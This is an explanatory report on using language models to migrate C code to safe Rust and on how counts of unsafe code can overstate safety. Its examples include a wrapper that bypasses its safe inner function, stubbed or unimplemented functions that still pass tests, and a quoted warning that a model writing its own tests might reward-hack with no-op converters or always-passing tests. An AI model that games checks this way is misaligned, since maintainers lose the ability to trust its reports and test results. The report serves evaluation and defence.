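This reasoning requires a complete count of unsafe code. Yao and colleagues take their safety measures from earlier work, including C2SaferRust, but Dehghan and colleagues found that C2SaferRust's counter skips methods. SpeC2Rust's output relies on methods, so that counter could report zero for a program that still contained unsafe code. Adding the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a package would rule this out, because the compiler then refuses to build the package if it contains any unsafe code.

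Eliminating all unsafe code would still not establish that the Rust program does everything the C program did. Yao and colleagues give an example from a competing tool, SmartC2Rust, which also left no unsafe code in `pwd`. The C version has a fallback for when the operating system cannot report the current directory, for example because the path is too long or the user lacks permission to read a parent directory. The fallback climbs the directory tree one level at a time and works out each directory's name by comparing identification numbers. SmartC2Rust replaced all of this with a call to `env::current_dir`, which queries the operating system. The translation passed the tests even though it lacks the fallback.

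SpeC2Rust kept the fallback climb, and Yao and colleagues present its version as faithful to the original. However, the listing in their paper first calls `env::current_dir` to record the starting directory and returns an error if that call fails. If the full program does the same, the fallback fails in the situation it is meant to handle. Both versions passed the tests, which is unsurprising because `pwd` had only two test cases.

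Some of SpeC2Rust's programs are also much smaller than the originals. `cat` shrank from 28,353 lines of C to 3,538 lines of Rust, and `pwd` from 25,790 to 2,134. GNU utilities carry a lot of code for old or unusual systems and define many functions that Rust's standard library supplies, which can explain much of the reduction. But dropping a feature also removes its unsafe code, and in the count this looks the same as a successful conversion. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that code paths not covered by the tests may be wrong.

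The SpeC2Rust paper also acknowledges that the model may have seen some of the programs in training. It may even have seen Rust versions of `cat` and `pwd`, because volunteers have been rewriting the GNU utilities in Rust for years. None of the eight projects is a library, so the result is not evidence about code that has to keep a C interface.

### What made C2Rust's output unsafe

The best breakdown of unsafe code in translated programs is *Translating C to Safer Rust* (2021), which predates the language-model tools. Emre, Schroeder and colleagues ran C2Rust on 12 open-source C programs, including a compiler, the compression tool bzip2 and the XML parser libxml2. Of the 5,292 functions in the output, 5,210 were unsafe. Emre and colleagues counted how often each kind of unsafe operation appears in the program text, and then how many functions depend on it. A function depends on an operation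 if it performs the operation or calls, directly or indirectly, a function that does.

| Cause | Occurrences | Functions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dereferencing a raw pointer | 76,416 | 4,650 |
| Using a mutable or external global variable | 9,119 | 3,376 |
| Calling an external function | 7,489 | 3,837 |
| Reading a field of a union | 1,295 | 600 |
| Allocating or freeing memory through C | 280 | 2,091 |
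| Unsafe cast | 246 | 1,591 |
| Inline assembly | 29 | 111 |

Dereferences make up about 80 per cent of the unsafe operations. Their lead is much smaller when measured by the number of functions affected, with external calls and global variables close behind. A few operations deep in a program can affect a large part of it. For example, 280 calls to C's memory allocator contribute to the unsafety of 2,091 functions.

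Most functions are unsafe for several of these reasons at once, so fixing one makes few of them safe. Emre and colleagues calculated that a tool would have to handle dereferences, memory allocation, external calls and global variables to make even half of the functions safe. About 6 per cent of the functions contained nothing unsafe, although C2Rust had marked them unsafe.

The same problem arises for individual pointers. Emre and colleagues traced why each one was a raw pointer. Some are used in arithmetic, some are passed to or received from an external function, and some use C's `void *`, a pointer with no declared type. More than one of these reasons applied to 76.9 per cent of raw-pointer declarations. For only 9.5 per cent, the sole obstacle was that the compiler lacked information about what owns the memory and how long it stays valid.

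Their tool, Laertes, targeted this last group. It turned raw pointers into references and used the compiler's errors to work out which ones could remain references. According to Nitin and colleagues, it converted about 8.3 per cent of raw pointers.

Emre's group returned to the problem in 2023 with *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*. Aliasing, where two pointers lead to the same memory, is common in C. In a doubly linked list, for example, the elements before and after a given element both point to it, and the program may modify it through either pointer. Rust's borrowing rules don't allow two such references at once. Nitin and colleagues put the share of raw pointers converted after this work at about 21 per cent. Crown, which handles only modifiable pointers that don't refer to arrays, converted about 37 per cent of those.

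The other pointers may not have been necessary. Emre and colleagues found that seven external functions accounted for 52 per cent of all external calls. The most frequently called functions print text, compare strings and copy memory, all of which can be done in safe Rust. C2Rust kept the C versions because its rules preserve the C program.

### What language models changed

A rule-based tool that changes a pointer's type keeps the rest of the design, so the change works only if the existing design already satisfies the borrow checker. A language model can also redesign the program so that it no longer needs the pointer.

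Yao and colleagues illustrate this with c4, a tiny C interpreter. It tracks its position in the source text with a global pointer, which C2Rust translates as a global raw pointer. The translated code then dereferences that pointer to read a character and uses pointer arithmetic to move on. SpeC2Rust's version stores the text in a vector of bytes and tracks the position with an index. The functions that used the global pointer become methods of a structure that holds the vector and index. An out-of-bounds index would stop the program instead of reading memory outside the vector.

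A capable model alone is not enough to remove unnecessary unsafe code. C2Rust's translation of c4 contains 309 raw-pointer dereferences. Using GPT-5.4, C2SaferRust removed two of them and SpeC2Rust removed them all, so the 307 that C2SaferRust left were not necessary. C2SaferRust probably removed so few because it has the model rewrite only functions, while c4 keeps much of its state in global variables.

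Nitin and colleagues describe other leftover unsafe code of this kind. C2SaferRust doesn't translate structure definitions, so functions that use structures containing raw pointers may still need unsafe code. The model also tends to wrap calls to C functions in unsafe blocks when it could replace them with Rust equivalents. As a result, calls inside unsafe code fell by only 8 per cent on average, the smallest reduction of the five measures. The tool also splits long functions into pieces. A piece from inside a function has to leave the variables it shares with the rest of the function unchanged, so raw pointers among those variables tend to remain.

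Models did not always do better than other methods, at least in early 2025. Nitin and colleagues compared C2SaferRust, which uses a model, with Laertes and Crown, which do not, on ten programs, though Crown ran on only four of them. C2SaferRust did best on unsafe lines in every program and removed the most dereferences in seven. But on `urlparser`, a small parsing library, Laertes removed 97 per cent of the dereferences and C2SaferRust removed 15 per cent. On the interpreter `lil`, Crown removed 55 per cent and C2SaferRust removed 13 per cent. These ten programs had no end-to-end tests, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the rewritten code still worked.

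### The audit of Bun's Rust port

A much larger case is Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript applications. Bun was originally written in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses that Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025 and that Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. The port turned 535,000 lines of Zig into 780,000 lines of Rust in 11 days, according to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*. As a first step, Bun deliberately kept the new code close to the Zig, which makes it easier to check that the two behave alike, and left the redesign for later.

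On 21 May 2026, before the port's release, Bun (2026) published an audit of the port's unsafe code. A text search found 13,365 unsafe blocks, or about 17 per thousand lines if the port was its reported size at the time. The audit sorts the blocks by cause, pattern and what could be done with them. Performance, habits carried over from Zig, and calls across the FFI together account for two-thirds of the blocks. Most of the blocks that come from Zig habits can be replaced, while most of those at the FFI have to stay, though behind a wrapper.

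The two largest of the 15 patterns conflict with Rust's borrowing rules, though Zig allows both. In one, a state machine's own code accesses it through a raw pointer. (A state machine is an object that moves through stages, such as a connection that opens, transfers data and closes.) In the other, code takes a read-only reference to an object and casts it to one that can modify the object.

To decide which unsafe code could be removed, two classifiers in the audit independently answered three questions about individual sites, and an adjudicator settled each disagreement by looking at the code. The first pass covered 3,531 sites, 2,750 of them in the two largest patterns. A site counted as fixed only if safe code could no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so adding a debug-only check or hiding the operation inside a function that merely looks safe was not enough.

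By that standard, about 9,300 of the blocks could become safe code and about 4,000 would remain. The audit sets out eight steps for this conversion. The first step repairs unsound functions that Bun declares safe, and it doesn't change the number of unsafe blocks.

Roughly 70 per cent of the unsafe code in a large AI-written port may be unconverted rather than necessary, but the audit's "removable" label is a prediction until someone makes the changes. The audit has measurements for individual sites only for the four largest patterns, and its outcomes for the other eleven are estimates. Bun published the audit about its own code and labels it as AI-generated, and Bun's parent company makes the model that did much of the port. The two classifiers could also have made the same mistakes if they were similar models. Outsiders can check the classifications because Bun published them along with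 the search command.

The audit's findings apply only partly to C because the audited code was ported from Zig. Zig's slices store their length, so Zig programmers need less pointer arithmetic, and a port from C would probably contain more of it. Code in both languages commonly uses one object through several pointers at once.

A search of the code earlier in May found 10,428 lines that open an unsafe block, in 736 files, according to a comment repeated in *AI and Rust triggers*, a thread on the FreeBSD forums. The difference from 13,365 doesn't necessarily mean that unsafe code increased, because the code was changing and the two searches may have used different patterns. Bun (2026) shipped the port in version 1.4 on 20 August, three months after the audit. There appears to be no public recount of the released version, so people outside the project can't easily tell how many of the 9,300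 blocks Bun has removed.

### Judging what is necessary

Whether an unsafe operation is necessary depends on what the migration has to keep. The unsafe code at a library's C interface is necessary only if existing C programs must still be able to call the library. For calls from Rust into C, Emre and colleagues note that a raw pointer passed to an external function can become a reference only if someone replaces the function. A team can do that if it calls C only to print text, but not if it has to keep a particular C library.

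It is harder to say whether unsafe code used for performance is necessary, because that depends on how much speed the owners are willing to give up and on measurements of how much slower safe code would be. One of Emre and colleagues' programs, the big-integer library libzahl, contains inline assembly that makes it faster on particular processors. Safe Rust could do the same arithmetic, perhaps more slowly. Bun also lists performance among its three main causes of unsafe code. A bounds check slows a program more in a loop that runs a billion times than in code that runs only at start-up.

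Sometimes the unsafe code is just the first solution the model produced. In the one program that AdaTrans repeatedly translated into unsafe Rust, the C code keeps its lookup tables in global variables, and the model copied them as mutable globals, which Rust treats as unsafe. Liu and colleagues point out that Rust has safe types for this purpose.

The paper also describes another problem, for which the model wrote a fresh translation three times. The first two versions used unsafe global variables. The third passed the data as function parameters and needed no unsafe code. It solved the problem after one more repair. An evaluator who saw only the first version might have concluded that the algorithm needed unsafe code.

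Counts can't make these distinctions because they include necessary and unconverted dereferences alike. Someone has to read each operation in context, which is why Okhravi and colleagues describe the code alongside TRACTOR's counts.

It is easier to show that unsafe code is unnecessary than to show that it is necessary. A safe version that behaves correctly and runs fast enough proves that the unsafe code was unnecessary. If a model or a programmer fails to write one, the unsafe code may be necessary, but a better attempt might have succeeded.

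## Calls between Rust and the remaining C

In a partly migrated program, Rust code calls C functions not yet translated, and C programs call Rust functions that have replaced C ones. A count of unsafe code can be low even if C still performs most of the computation or C callers never reach the safe Rust.

### What to count in each direction

Rust code declares each C function that it calls in an `extern` block, and the linker, which joins compiled files into a program, later finds the function by its name, or symbol. Three numbers describe how much a Rust program depends on C in this way:

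- the number of imported functions, meaning the C functions that it declares;
- the number of call sites, meaning the places in the Rust code that call them;
- the number of lines of C still linked into the program.

The amount of linked C matters most, because a single call can run a whole parser, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A `link` attribute in the Rust source can name a C library, but according to Rust's *External blocks*, the attribute may sit on an empty `extern` block, even in a different package from the code that calls the library. By default the attribute refers to a dynamic library, which is loaded from a separate file when the program runs, so the executable need not contain the C. An evaluator therefore has to work from the build's full list of libraries and decide which ones count. On Linux, Rust's standard library normally relies on the system's C library, so almost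 no program would score zero if that library counted.

A Rust interface can contain very little unsafe code and still have a whole C library behind it. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose agents write safe Rust functions around C libraries that stay in place. The system covered 41.9 per cent of the public interface of libgit2, which implements the version-control system Git, and 42.8 per cent of that of ffmpeg, an audio and video library. Of the new Rust functions meant for programmers to use, only 1.6 per cent (libgit2) and 0.4 per cent (ffmpeg) are unsafe, but the C code still implements the libraries' functionality. Momeu and colleagues acknowledge this and present such interfaces as a step towards translation, but someone who compared only the percentages could mistake the result for a nearly finished migration.

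Momeu and colleagues also object to tools that count unsafe code by its syntax or by a function's declared visibility, when what matters is what a package's users can reach. Their tool, ffimap, runs inside the compiler after type checking. It counts the public unsafe functions and the raw pointers in the signatures of public safe ones. These counts describe how safe the interface is to use, so an evaluator would still need to report the linked C separately.

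In the other direction, the main thing to count is exported symbols, the functions that C programs can find by name. Each one needs some unsafe code. The slice version of `sum`, renamed `sum_inner`, could serve C callers through a wrapper like this:

```rust
#[no_mangle]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum(p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    sum_inner(std::slice::from_raw_parts(p, n))
}
```

The C caller supplies an address and a length, and `from_raw_parts` combines them into a slice. The function is unsafe because the compiler cannot check that the address is valid or the length correct. Even a better translator could not avoid such an operation as long as C callers pass pointers to arrays. An exported function that takes only integers would not need it, but fixing the function's C name with `no_mangle` is also an unsafe operation in Rust. A library that must keep its C interface therefore can't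 reach zero unsafe operations. It is fairer to report those in the wrappers separately from those in the rest of the library, where zero may be possible.

### The safe function that nothing called

That separation only works if the wrappers are really wrappers. The wrapper that Okhravi and colleagues found in one TRACTOR team's output was not, because it duplicated the safe inner function instead of calling it. They identify neither the team nor the function, but `sum` can illustrate the problem. Suppose the exported function has the body of the literal version, with its moving raw pointer, and `sum_inner` sits unused beside it:

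```
Thin wrapper                     Bypassed inner function

C program                        C program
    |                                |
    v                                v
sum (unsafe):                    sum (unsafe):
converts the types               adds up the array
    |
    v
sum_inner (safe):                sum_inner (safe):
adds up the array                adds up the array, no callers
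```

| | Thin wrapper | Bypassed inner function |
|---|---|---|
| Functions declared safe | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Operations needing an unsafe context | 1 | 3 |
| Safe functions that a C caller can reach | 1 | 0 |

The count of safe functions is the same for both versions. If a library had 100 exported functions, all built like the one on the right, half of its 200 functions would count as safe, although C callers would never run any of the safe ones. The unused functions would also lower the percentage of unsafe lines by adding safe lines to the total.

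Tests do not reveal the problem either. To test a library, Okhravi and colleagues load the compiled file, call a function by its symbol and compare the result with the expected output. In the bypassed version, this tests the unsafe copy, so the library would pass even if the safe function returned the wrong answer for every input.

The operation count differs, but an evaluator who has only the bypassed version cannot tell that three is too many. Some wrappers need many unsafe operations just to convert types. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) shows how the translator that Intel is building for the programme converts a linked list from C to Rust. The converter dereferences a raw pointer, copies the data, checks whether there is a next element and, if so, calls itself on that element. C-style program logic would contain the same kinds of steps.

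An exported function may legitimately be a wrapper around safe code or a direct unsafe implementation. Okhravi and colleagues say that this distinction can't be drawn automatically, because deciding whether a function only translates types or also implements program logic requires "higher-level reasoning" about what the code is for.

A program can, however, check whether C callers reach the safe function. It marks the exported symbols and every function they call, directly or indirectly. For the thin wrapper, it marks both `sum` and `sum_inner`, so the share of safe functions among those marked stays at 50 per cent. For the bypassed version, it marks only `sum`, and the share falls to zero.

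The Rust compiler does a similar search and warns about unused functions. TRACTOR's automated style measures include these dead-code warnings. But the compiler does not warn about public functions that a library offers to other Rust packages, because those packages might call them. A translator can also turn the warning off with one line at the top of a file, as C2Rust does in its version of "Hello World". Okhravi and colleagues have seen translations that suppress style warnings across a whole project, and their automated measure can't yet distinguish this from a justified exception.

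The search also needs a complete set of starting points, including callbacks. These are Rust functions that C code can call without an exported symbol because Rust has given it their addresses. Sartakov allows only functions that take part directly in the FFI boundary, such as callbacks, to use the C calling convention. Under that rule, an evaluator can find the callbacks by listing the functions declared `extern "C"`.

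Function pointers inside the Rust code are harder, because the search may not be able to determine which function a pointer will refer to at run time. A conservative search marks every candidate, so its results are reliable for the functions it leaves unmarked, but some of the marked functions may never run.

Even a function that runs may contribute nothing. If the unsafe `sum` called `sum_inner` only for empty arrays and handled all other arrays itself, the search would still mark `sum_inner` as reachable. A coverage tool, which records the lines that run during a test, would show that the line in `sum_inner` that adds to the total never runs, however many arrays the tests pass to `sum`.

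Another solution is to restrict what a wrapper may contain. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from C2Rust's output and splits each function into a safe inner function and a wrapper that keeps the old name and raw-pointer signature. The wrapper's body may consist only of fixed templates that convert one parameter at a time, so it cannot hold a second copy of the logic. Once all the functions have been split this way, fixed rules remove the wrappers and rewrite the Rust callers to use the inner functions directly.

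The method does not make every function safe. If a translation fails, the original unsafe body stays in the program, and an agent tries again later with access to the whole codebase. Programs outside the project can't be rewritten this way, so a library with C users would have to keep its wrappers. But an evaluator could automatically check those wrappers against the templates, avoiding the judgement that Okhravi and colleagues found impossible to automate.

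### Imported C functions that are declared safe

Calls from Rust into C normally show up in a count of unsafe operations. Since Rust 1.82, however, a programmer can declare that an imported function is safe to call. In the block below, the first two declarations follow an example in Google's *Unsafe External Functions*, part of a Rust course, and the third is a hypothetical addition:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
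    safe fn abs(x: i32) -> i32;
    unsafe fn strlen(s: *const c_char) -> usize;
    safe fn parse_packet(p: *const u8, n: usize) -> i32;
}
```

`strlen` measures a string by reading memory until it finds a zero byte, so the caller has to supply a valid pointer. `abs` returns the absolute value of an integer and uses no pointers, so a caller can do little wrong. Declaring it safe still slightly overstates its safety, because the C standard leaves `abs` undefined for the most negative integer, although common implementations return a number. `parse_packet` takes an arbitrary address and length, so declaring it safe is wrong.

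The compiler accepts all three. In the design proposal for this feature, Rust's developers explain that the compiler cannot verify declarations of foreign functions, so whoever writes the block of declarations is responsible for their correctness. The word `unsafe` at the top of that block marks this responsibility. The developers wanted programmers to be able to call a function like C's square root, which accepts any number, without wrapping every call in an unsafe block.

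As a result, calls to `parse_packet` no longer need an unsafe context. If a program calls it in 50 places, changing one word in the declaration removes 50 unsafe operations from the count, though the same C code still runs. The block still contains the `unsafe` keyword, but one block can declare any number of functions. The interface is unsound only because this declaration is false, and an accurate one would leave the same C in place. The numbers of imported functions, call sites and linked lines of C stay the same, provided the tool counts calls to every imported function, not just the unsafe ones. The tool should also match functions by symbol, because a `link_name` attribute lets a programmer import a C function under a different Rust name.

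This also limits what `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` can establish. A package with that line can't contain an `unsafe extern` block, but it can call a C function that another package has declared safe and made public. An evaluator who wants to know whether C remains has to check the dependencies as well.

### IDEAS and the shrinking C remainder

Intel's translator, IDEAS, keeps safe Rust, wrappers and leftover C in separate places, so that an evaluator can measure each on its own. Its output for a library consists of three crates, Rust's term for separately compiled packages:

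- The core crate contains the translated program. Every module in it begins with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`.
- The wrapper crate contains the functions that C code calls, which may be unsafe.
- The remainder crate contains the C code that IDEAS has not yet replaced, merged into a single source file.

IDEAS works through the C program one symbol (a function, data structure or global variable) at a time, starting with those that others depend on. It translates symbols that depend on each other as a group. A model first translates the symbol into safe Rust, and IDEAS repeats the request if the result does not compile. The tool bindgen then generates a wrapper's signature from the C code, and the model fills in the body. IDEAS rejects the answer if the model has changed even one byte of the signature. The wrapper then replaces the C original in a program that is part C and part Rust. If that program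 passes the available tests, IDEAS moves on to the next symbol.

The size of the remainder file directly measures how much of the project's own C is left. *IDEAS*, the project's README, describes the file as shrinking during translation until a developer can drop it. The total amount of unsafe code may increase during this process. By default every symbol gets a wrapper, including private functions that no outside program calls, so the wrapper crate grows as the C disappears. Arvinte and Cornelius accept unsafe code at this boundary only as an intermediate stage. Their last step removes the wrappers, which also ends compatibility with C callers.

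IDEAS checks the signature of each wrapper but not whether its body calls the core crate. A model could therefore repeat the case that the TRACTOR evaluators found, and the tests would still pass because they go through the wrapper. The README describes a related problem. To save money, IDEAS does not normally show the model the wrappers it has already written, which can hurt results when one wrapper needs to call others without duplicating much of their logic. The layout makes missing calls easy to check for, since each wrapper should contain a call into the core crate. A wrapper also can't pass the call back to the C original, because IDEAS removes the original once its replacement works.

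The core crate can also be safe but incomplete. Arvinte and Cornelius used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate a command-line program based on libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C, and deliberately gave the model no tests. The resulting Rust, about 116,000 lines, compiled and contained no unsafe blocks. `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The model had compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. It had also left several file-system functions as stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work, and parts of Git's object database were missing.

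The repairs took eight hours of human work and about $6.50 in model costs. Afterward, the program ran its benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. The repairs fixed faults that appeared when someone ran the program, so a stub in a function that nobody runs could remain, and no count of unsafe code would include it.

Tests reduce this risk if they are good enough. On TRACTOR's second set of test programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test for 75 of 80 projects and GPT-5.4 for 70 when expert-written tests guided the translation. These tests cover only behaviour that C defines, so they include no inputs that make the C program overflow a buffer.

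Letting a model write the tests itself also risks reward hacking, in which the model satisfies a check without doing the task. IDEAS requests a data structure, the functions that convert it between C and Rust, and the tests of those functions in a single prompt. Arvinte and Cornelius warn of reward hacking, for example by a model that writes a converter that converts nothing or a test that always passes.

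They also had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for the C code of 68 libraries. The tests called only public functions and covered 88 per cent of the branches on average. Coverage stayed low in two libraries, and manual inspection showed that the remaining code could not be reached through public functions. Running such tests on a translation while recording coverage in the core crate would reveal an inner function that its wrapper bypassed.

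### CRUST-Bench and interfaces fixed in advance

IDEAS chooses the safe Rust interface during translation. Khatry, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CRUST-Bench*, fix it beforehand. They collected 100 C projects, averaging 958 lines, and wrote a safe Rust interface for each by hand, 3,085 functions in all. One project stores data in a tree and looks up entries with a function that takes raw pointers. Its signatures in C and in the prescribed Rust are:

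```
C:     value_t* find_value(node_t* self, void* key, size_t key_len)
Rust:  fn find_value(&self, key_hash: u32, key: Vec<u8>,
                     key_len: usize) -> Option<Value>
```

The Rust version takes the key as a vector of bytes, and its return type requires the caller to handle a missing entry, where C would return a null pointer. The model receives the C source, the interface and the tests, and must write the function bodies. A translation succeeds if it conforms to the interface, compiles and passes every test. Khatry and colleagues checked that the interfaces were workable by implementing 20 of the projects themselves, and their implementations passed all the tests.

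Because the interface is fixed, a function that keeps its raw-pointer signature doesn't count as translated. The tests are written in Rust and call the safe functions directly, so a safe function that does nothing useful will fail if a test covers it. This rules out the bypass that Okhravi and colleagues saw, at least for tested functions. In 2025, the best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 48 of the 100 projects after three rounds of repair using compiler errors and test results. Newer models would probably do better.

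The three conditions for success allow unsafe code inside a function. Khatry and colleagues instruct the models to avoid it and report its use separately, but they note that a project can still build with it. Claude Opus 4 used unsafe or experimental features in 6 per cent of projects on its first attempt and in none after repair. A translation that calls C inside a function with a safe signature could also meet all three conditions. Khatry and colleagues tell the models not to use the C library, and they left C2Rust and similar tools out of the comparison partly because those tools' output depends on that library. Adding `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` and checking the dependencies would enforce the instruction.

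A project can also count as a success with unimplemented functions if no test calls them. The tests cover an average of 67 per cent of the C code in the 25 projects measured, out of 100. Every function in the interface starts out with the body `unimplemented!()`, a placeholder that compiles and stops the program only if something calls it. Khatry and colleagues found unimplemented or incomplete code in 27 per cent of o3's projects even after repair.

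CRUST-Bench also leaves out C callers. A library that passes would still need a wrapper for each function before existing C programs could use it, and the benchmark does not test whether those wrappers would call the safe code.

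## Unsafe operations inside functions declared safe

A translator can delete `unsafe` from a function's signature and leave the unsafe operations in its body, as in the version of `sum` that took a raw pointer under a safe signature. The program still compiles, behaves as before and scores better on most counts of unsafe code, but the function is often unsound, and callers get no warning that they must meet a condition such as passing a valid pointer.

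### A safe signature with a raw pointer in it

Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, compared several Rust versions of seven GNU utilities, including C2Rust's and C2SaferRust's. One of their examples is `dot_or_dotdot`, which recognises the names `.` and `..` that stand for the current directory and its parent. C2Rust's version follows the C:

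```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn dot_or_dotdot(mut file_name: *const libc::c_char) -> bool {
    if *file_name.offset(0) as i32 == '.' as i32 {
        let sep: libc::c_char = *file_name.offset(
            ((*file_name.offset(1) as i32 == '.' as i32) as i32 + 1) as isize);
        return sep == 0 || sep as i32 == '/' as i32;
    } else {
        return false;
    }
}
```

If the first byte is a dot, the function skips a second dot if present, then checks whether the next byte is a slash or the zero that ends a C string. It doesn't check that `file_name` points to a string. The `unsafe` in its signature makes the caller responsible for that.

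The model in C2SaferRust rewrote the function to begin like this, with only safe string methods after the second line of the body:

```rust
fn dot_or_dotdot(file_name: *const libc::c_char) -> bool {
    let c_str = unsafe { std::ffi::CStr::from_ptr(file_name) };
    let file_name_str = c_str.to_string_lossy();
```

`CStr::from_ptr` is an unsafe function that takes the address of a C string and reads until it finds the final zero. The parameter is still a raw pointer, but the signature no longer warns anyone about it. One line of safe code is enough to trigger undefined behaviour:

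```rust
dot_or_dotdot(std::ptr::null());
```

`from_ptr` then tries to read a string at address zero. Most systems would stop the program at that point. The next call is worse, because it may appear to work:

```rust
let p = {
    let name = CString::new("..").unwrap();
    name.as_ptr()
};                      // Rust frees name here
dot_or_dotdot(p);       // reads freed memory
```

This is a use-after-free in code that does not contain the word `unsafe`. The borrow checker does not catch it because a raw pointer does not record how long its target lives.

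The new version also requires more of its callers than the old one. If a caller passes the address of a one-byte array that holds the letter `x`, C2Rust's version reads that byte and returns false because it isn't a dot. The model's version keeps reading past the end of the array to look for a zero byte.

The counts still improve. The C2Rust version contains six operations that need an unsafe context (three calls to `offset` and three dereferences), and the model's version contains one. Calling the function is also no longer an unsafe operation.

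The function is private to its module and its existing callers presumably pass valid strings, so the utility may well have no new bug. But the compiler won't catch a bad call added by the next person or model to edit that module. Tadesse and colleagues recommend keeping `unsafe` on the signature unless the function fully contains the risk. A better repair is to change the parameter to `&CStr`, a reference to a string known to end in a zero byte, because then none of the bad calls above would compile.

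Two other functions in their examples, `xrealloc` and `set_program_name`, also take raw pointers under safe signatures. `set_program_name` stores its pointer in global variables, so a safe caller could free the string and cause an error later, in whatever function reads those variables. The rewrite also has a logic error. The C code checks whether the seven characters before the program's name are `/.libs/`, but the model's version searches for `/.libs/` in the part of the path after the last slash. That part cannot contain a slash, so the code that handles a match never runs. The tests that C2SaferRust runs on each rewrite missed both problems.

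### Why one unsafe block can involve a whole module

A raw pointer in a signature is at least easy to spot. The same fault is harder to see when the pointer sits inside a structure, as in this made-up example:

```rust
pub struct Packet {
    data: *const u8,
    len: usize,
}

impl Packet {
    pub fn byte(&self, i: usize) -> u8 {
        assert!(i < self.len);
        unsafe { *self.data.add(i) }
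    }
    pub fn grow(&mut self, n: usize) {
        self.len += n;
    }
}
```

`byte` takes no raw pointer and checks the index before it reads. It is correct as long as `len` never exceeds the number of bytes `data` points to. `grow` breaks that rule without any unsafe operation, so the compiler accepts it. After `packet.grow(100)`, safe code can read up to 100 bytes past the end of the packet, which is the kind of error that caused Heartbleed.

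A reviewer who reads only the unsafe block will find nothing wrong with it, so they have to read every function that can change `data` or `len`. Both fields are private, so those functions are all in the same module (or in modules nested inside it), and the module is the smallest unit a reviewer can safely judge on its own. If the fields were public, any function in the program could break the rule.

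That matters for translated code because C has no private fields and C2Rust makes the fields of its structures public. If a translator keeps those structures and adds safe functions on top, the soundness of each unsafe block depends on the whole program. Okhravi and colleagues' style rubric lists making every item public as one sign of the lowest grade for project structure.

Recent models still make this kind of mistake. A bug report on Bun's port, reposted by Random Chaos, describes a type that lets safe code read its bytes after freeing them. Human programmers make it too, sometimes where no pointer is visible. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'undefined-behavior'* includes a 2026 notice about cgmath, a mathematics library, where swapping two columns of a matrix can cause undefined behaviour if both column numbers are the same. RustSec labels the notice "unsoundness" and files it as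 information rather than as a vulnerability. An unsound function does harm only when a program calls it in a way that triggers the undefined behaviour.

It is not always obvious which function should be marked unsafe. In `Packet`, marking `grow` as unsafe would solve the problem, although its body is a single addition. Rust's developers are drafting a standard on when to declare a function safe, and they report a fierce discussion about the function `new_unchecked`.

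### What supports a new safe signature

*Where Does the Performance Go?* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presented PERFR, which uses a model to speed up C2Rust's output. The share of functions declared unsafe fell from 99.8 per cent to 60.5 per cent.

This figure is based on function signatures. A function can lose its unsafe marking because it never needed one, because a rewrite removed the dangerous operations, or because a rewrite moved them into an unsafe block. Emre and colleagues found in 2021 that about 6 per cent of the functions in C2Rust's output contained nothing unsafe. If that share is similar here, most of the 39-percentage-point fall must come from rewriting, but the figure does not show whether the rewrites removed the operations or enclosed them in unsafe blocks.

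PERFR keeps a rewrite if the program runs faster and its output still matches the C program's on a set of workloads. Yuan and colleagues tested the tool on 12 projects they had not used to develop it. The output matched for all 41 tasks, such as compressing a file, and 40 ran faster than in C2Rust's version. These results are good evidence that the programs still work, but they are not evidence of soundness, because a workload makes only the calls that the program already makes, with arguments that are normally valid.

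A test of speed may favour unsound code. One cause of slowness that Yuan and colleagues looked for was code that handles failed bounds checks, which the C does not have. A rewrite can soundly remove a redundant check, for example by looping over a slice directly, but it can also remove a check that the program needs. Both rewrites run faster and give the same output on valid input. PERFR has the model judge whether an optimisation's preconditions hold before applying it, but this does not prove that they do.

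If a function with a safe signature contains an unsafe block, somebody has to argue that the block is sound. Rust programmers conventionally write this argument in a comment that begins with `SAFETY`. In the TRACTOR rubric, error handling and unsafe code are graded out of 5. Unsafe code hidden in a safe function without a documented boundary is typical of a 2, and narrow unsafe blocks with `SAFETY` comments are typical of a 3. Higher grades require a safe interface with its conditions documented in the code. A model can write a convincing but false comment, so the evaluators still have to check the reasoning.

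Clippy can catch some of these cases automatically, because one of its rules flags public safe functions that dereference a raw pointer parameter. It would not flag `dot_or_dotdot`, which is private, or `Packet`, which keeps its pointer in a field. The rule belongs to Clippy's correctness group, and under the rubric any finding from that group caps the grade at 2. However, this grade is part of TRACTOR's style assessment, and deleting `unsafe` from a signature improves the separate safety count.

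### When the C source itself has undefined behaviour

A translator faces a related choice when the C program is already faulty. Take the unchecked C loop from the introduction, which fills an eight-byte buffer, and suppose that nine bytes arrive. Okhravi and colleagues first ask whether the translator recognises the problem at all. If it does, it has to decide whether to keep the program's behaviour and whether to write safe or unsafe Rust. For the buffer, the main options are:

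| Translation | What happens to the ninth byte |
|---|---|
| Keep the write through a raw pointer | It overwrites whatever follows the buffer, as in C |
| Use an ordinary Rust index | The bounds check stops the program |
| Add an explicit length check | The program reports an error |
| Ignore input that does not fit | The program drops the byte and carries on |

Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change of behaviour the worst outcome, which rules out the last option unless a developer has approved it. They rate preserving the undefined behaviour as better, since the Rust at least matches the C. They leave open whether it is better to preserve the undefined behaviour or to handle the error, either explicitly or through Rust's own checks. For a program that reads data from a network, stopping seems clearly preferable to memory corruption, though it lets an attacker shut the program down.

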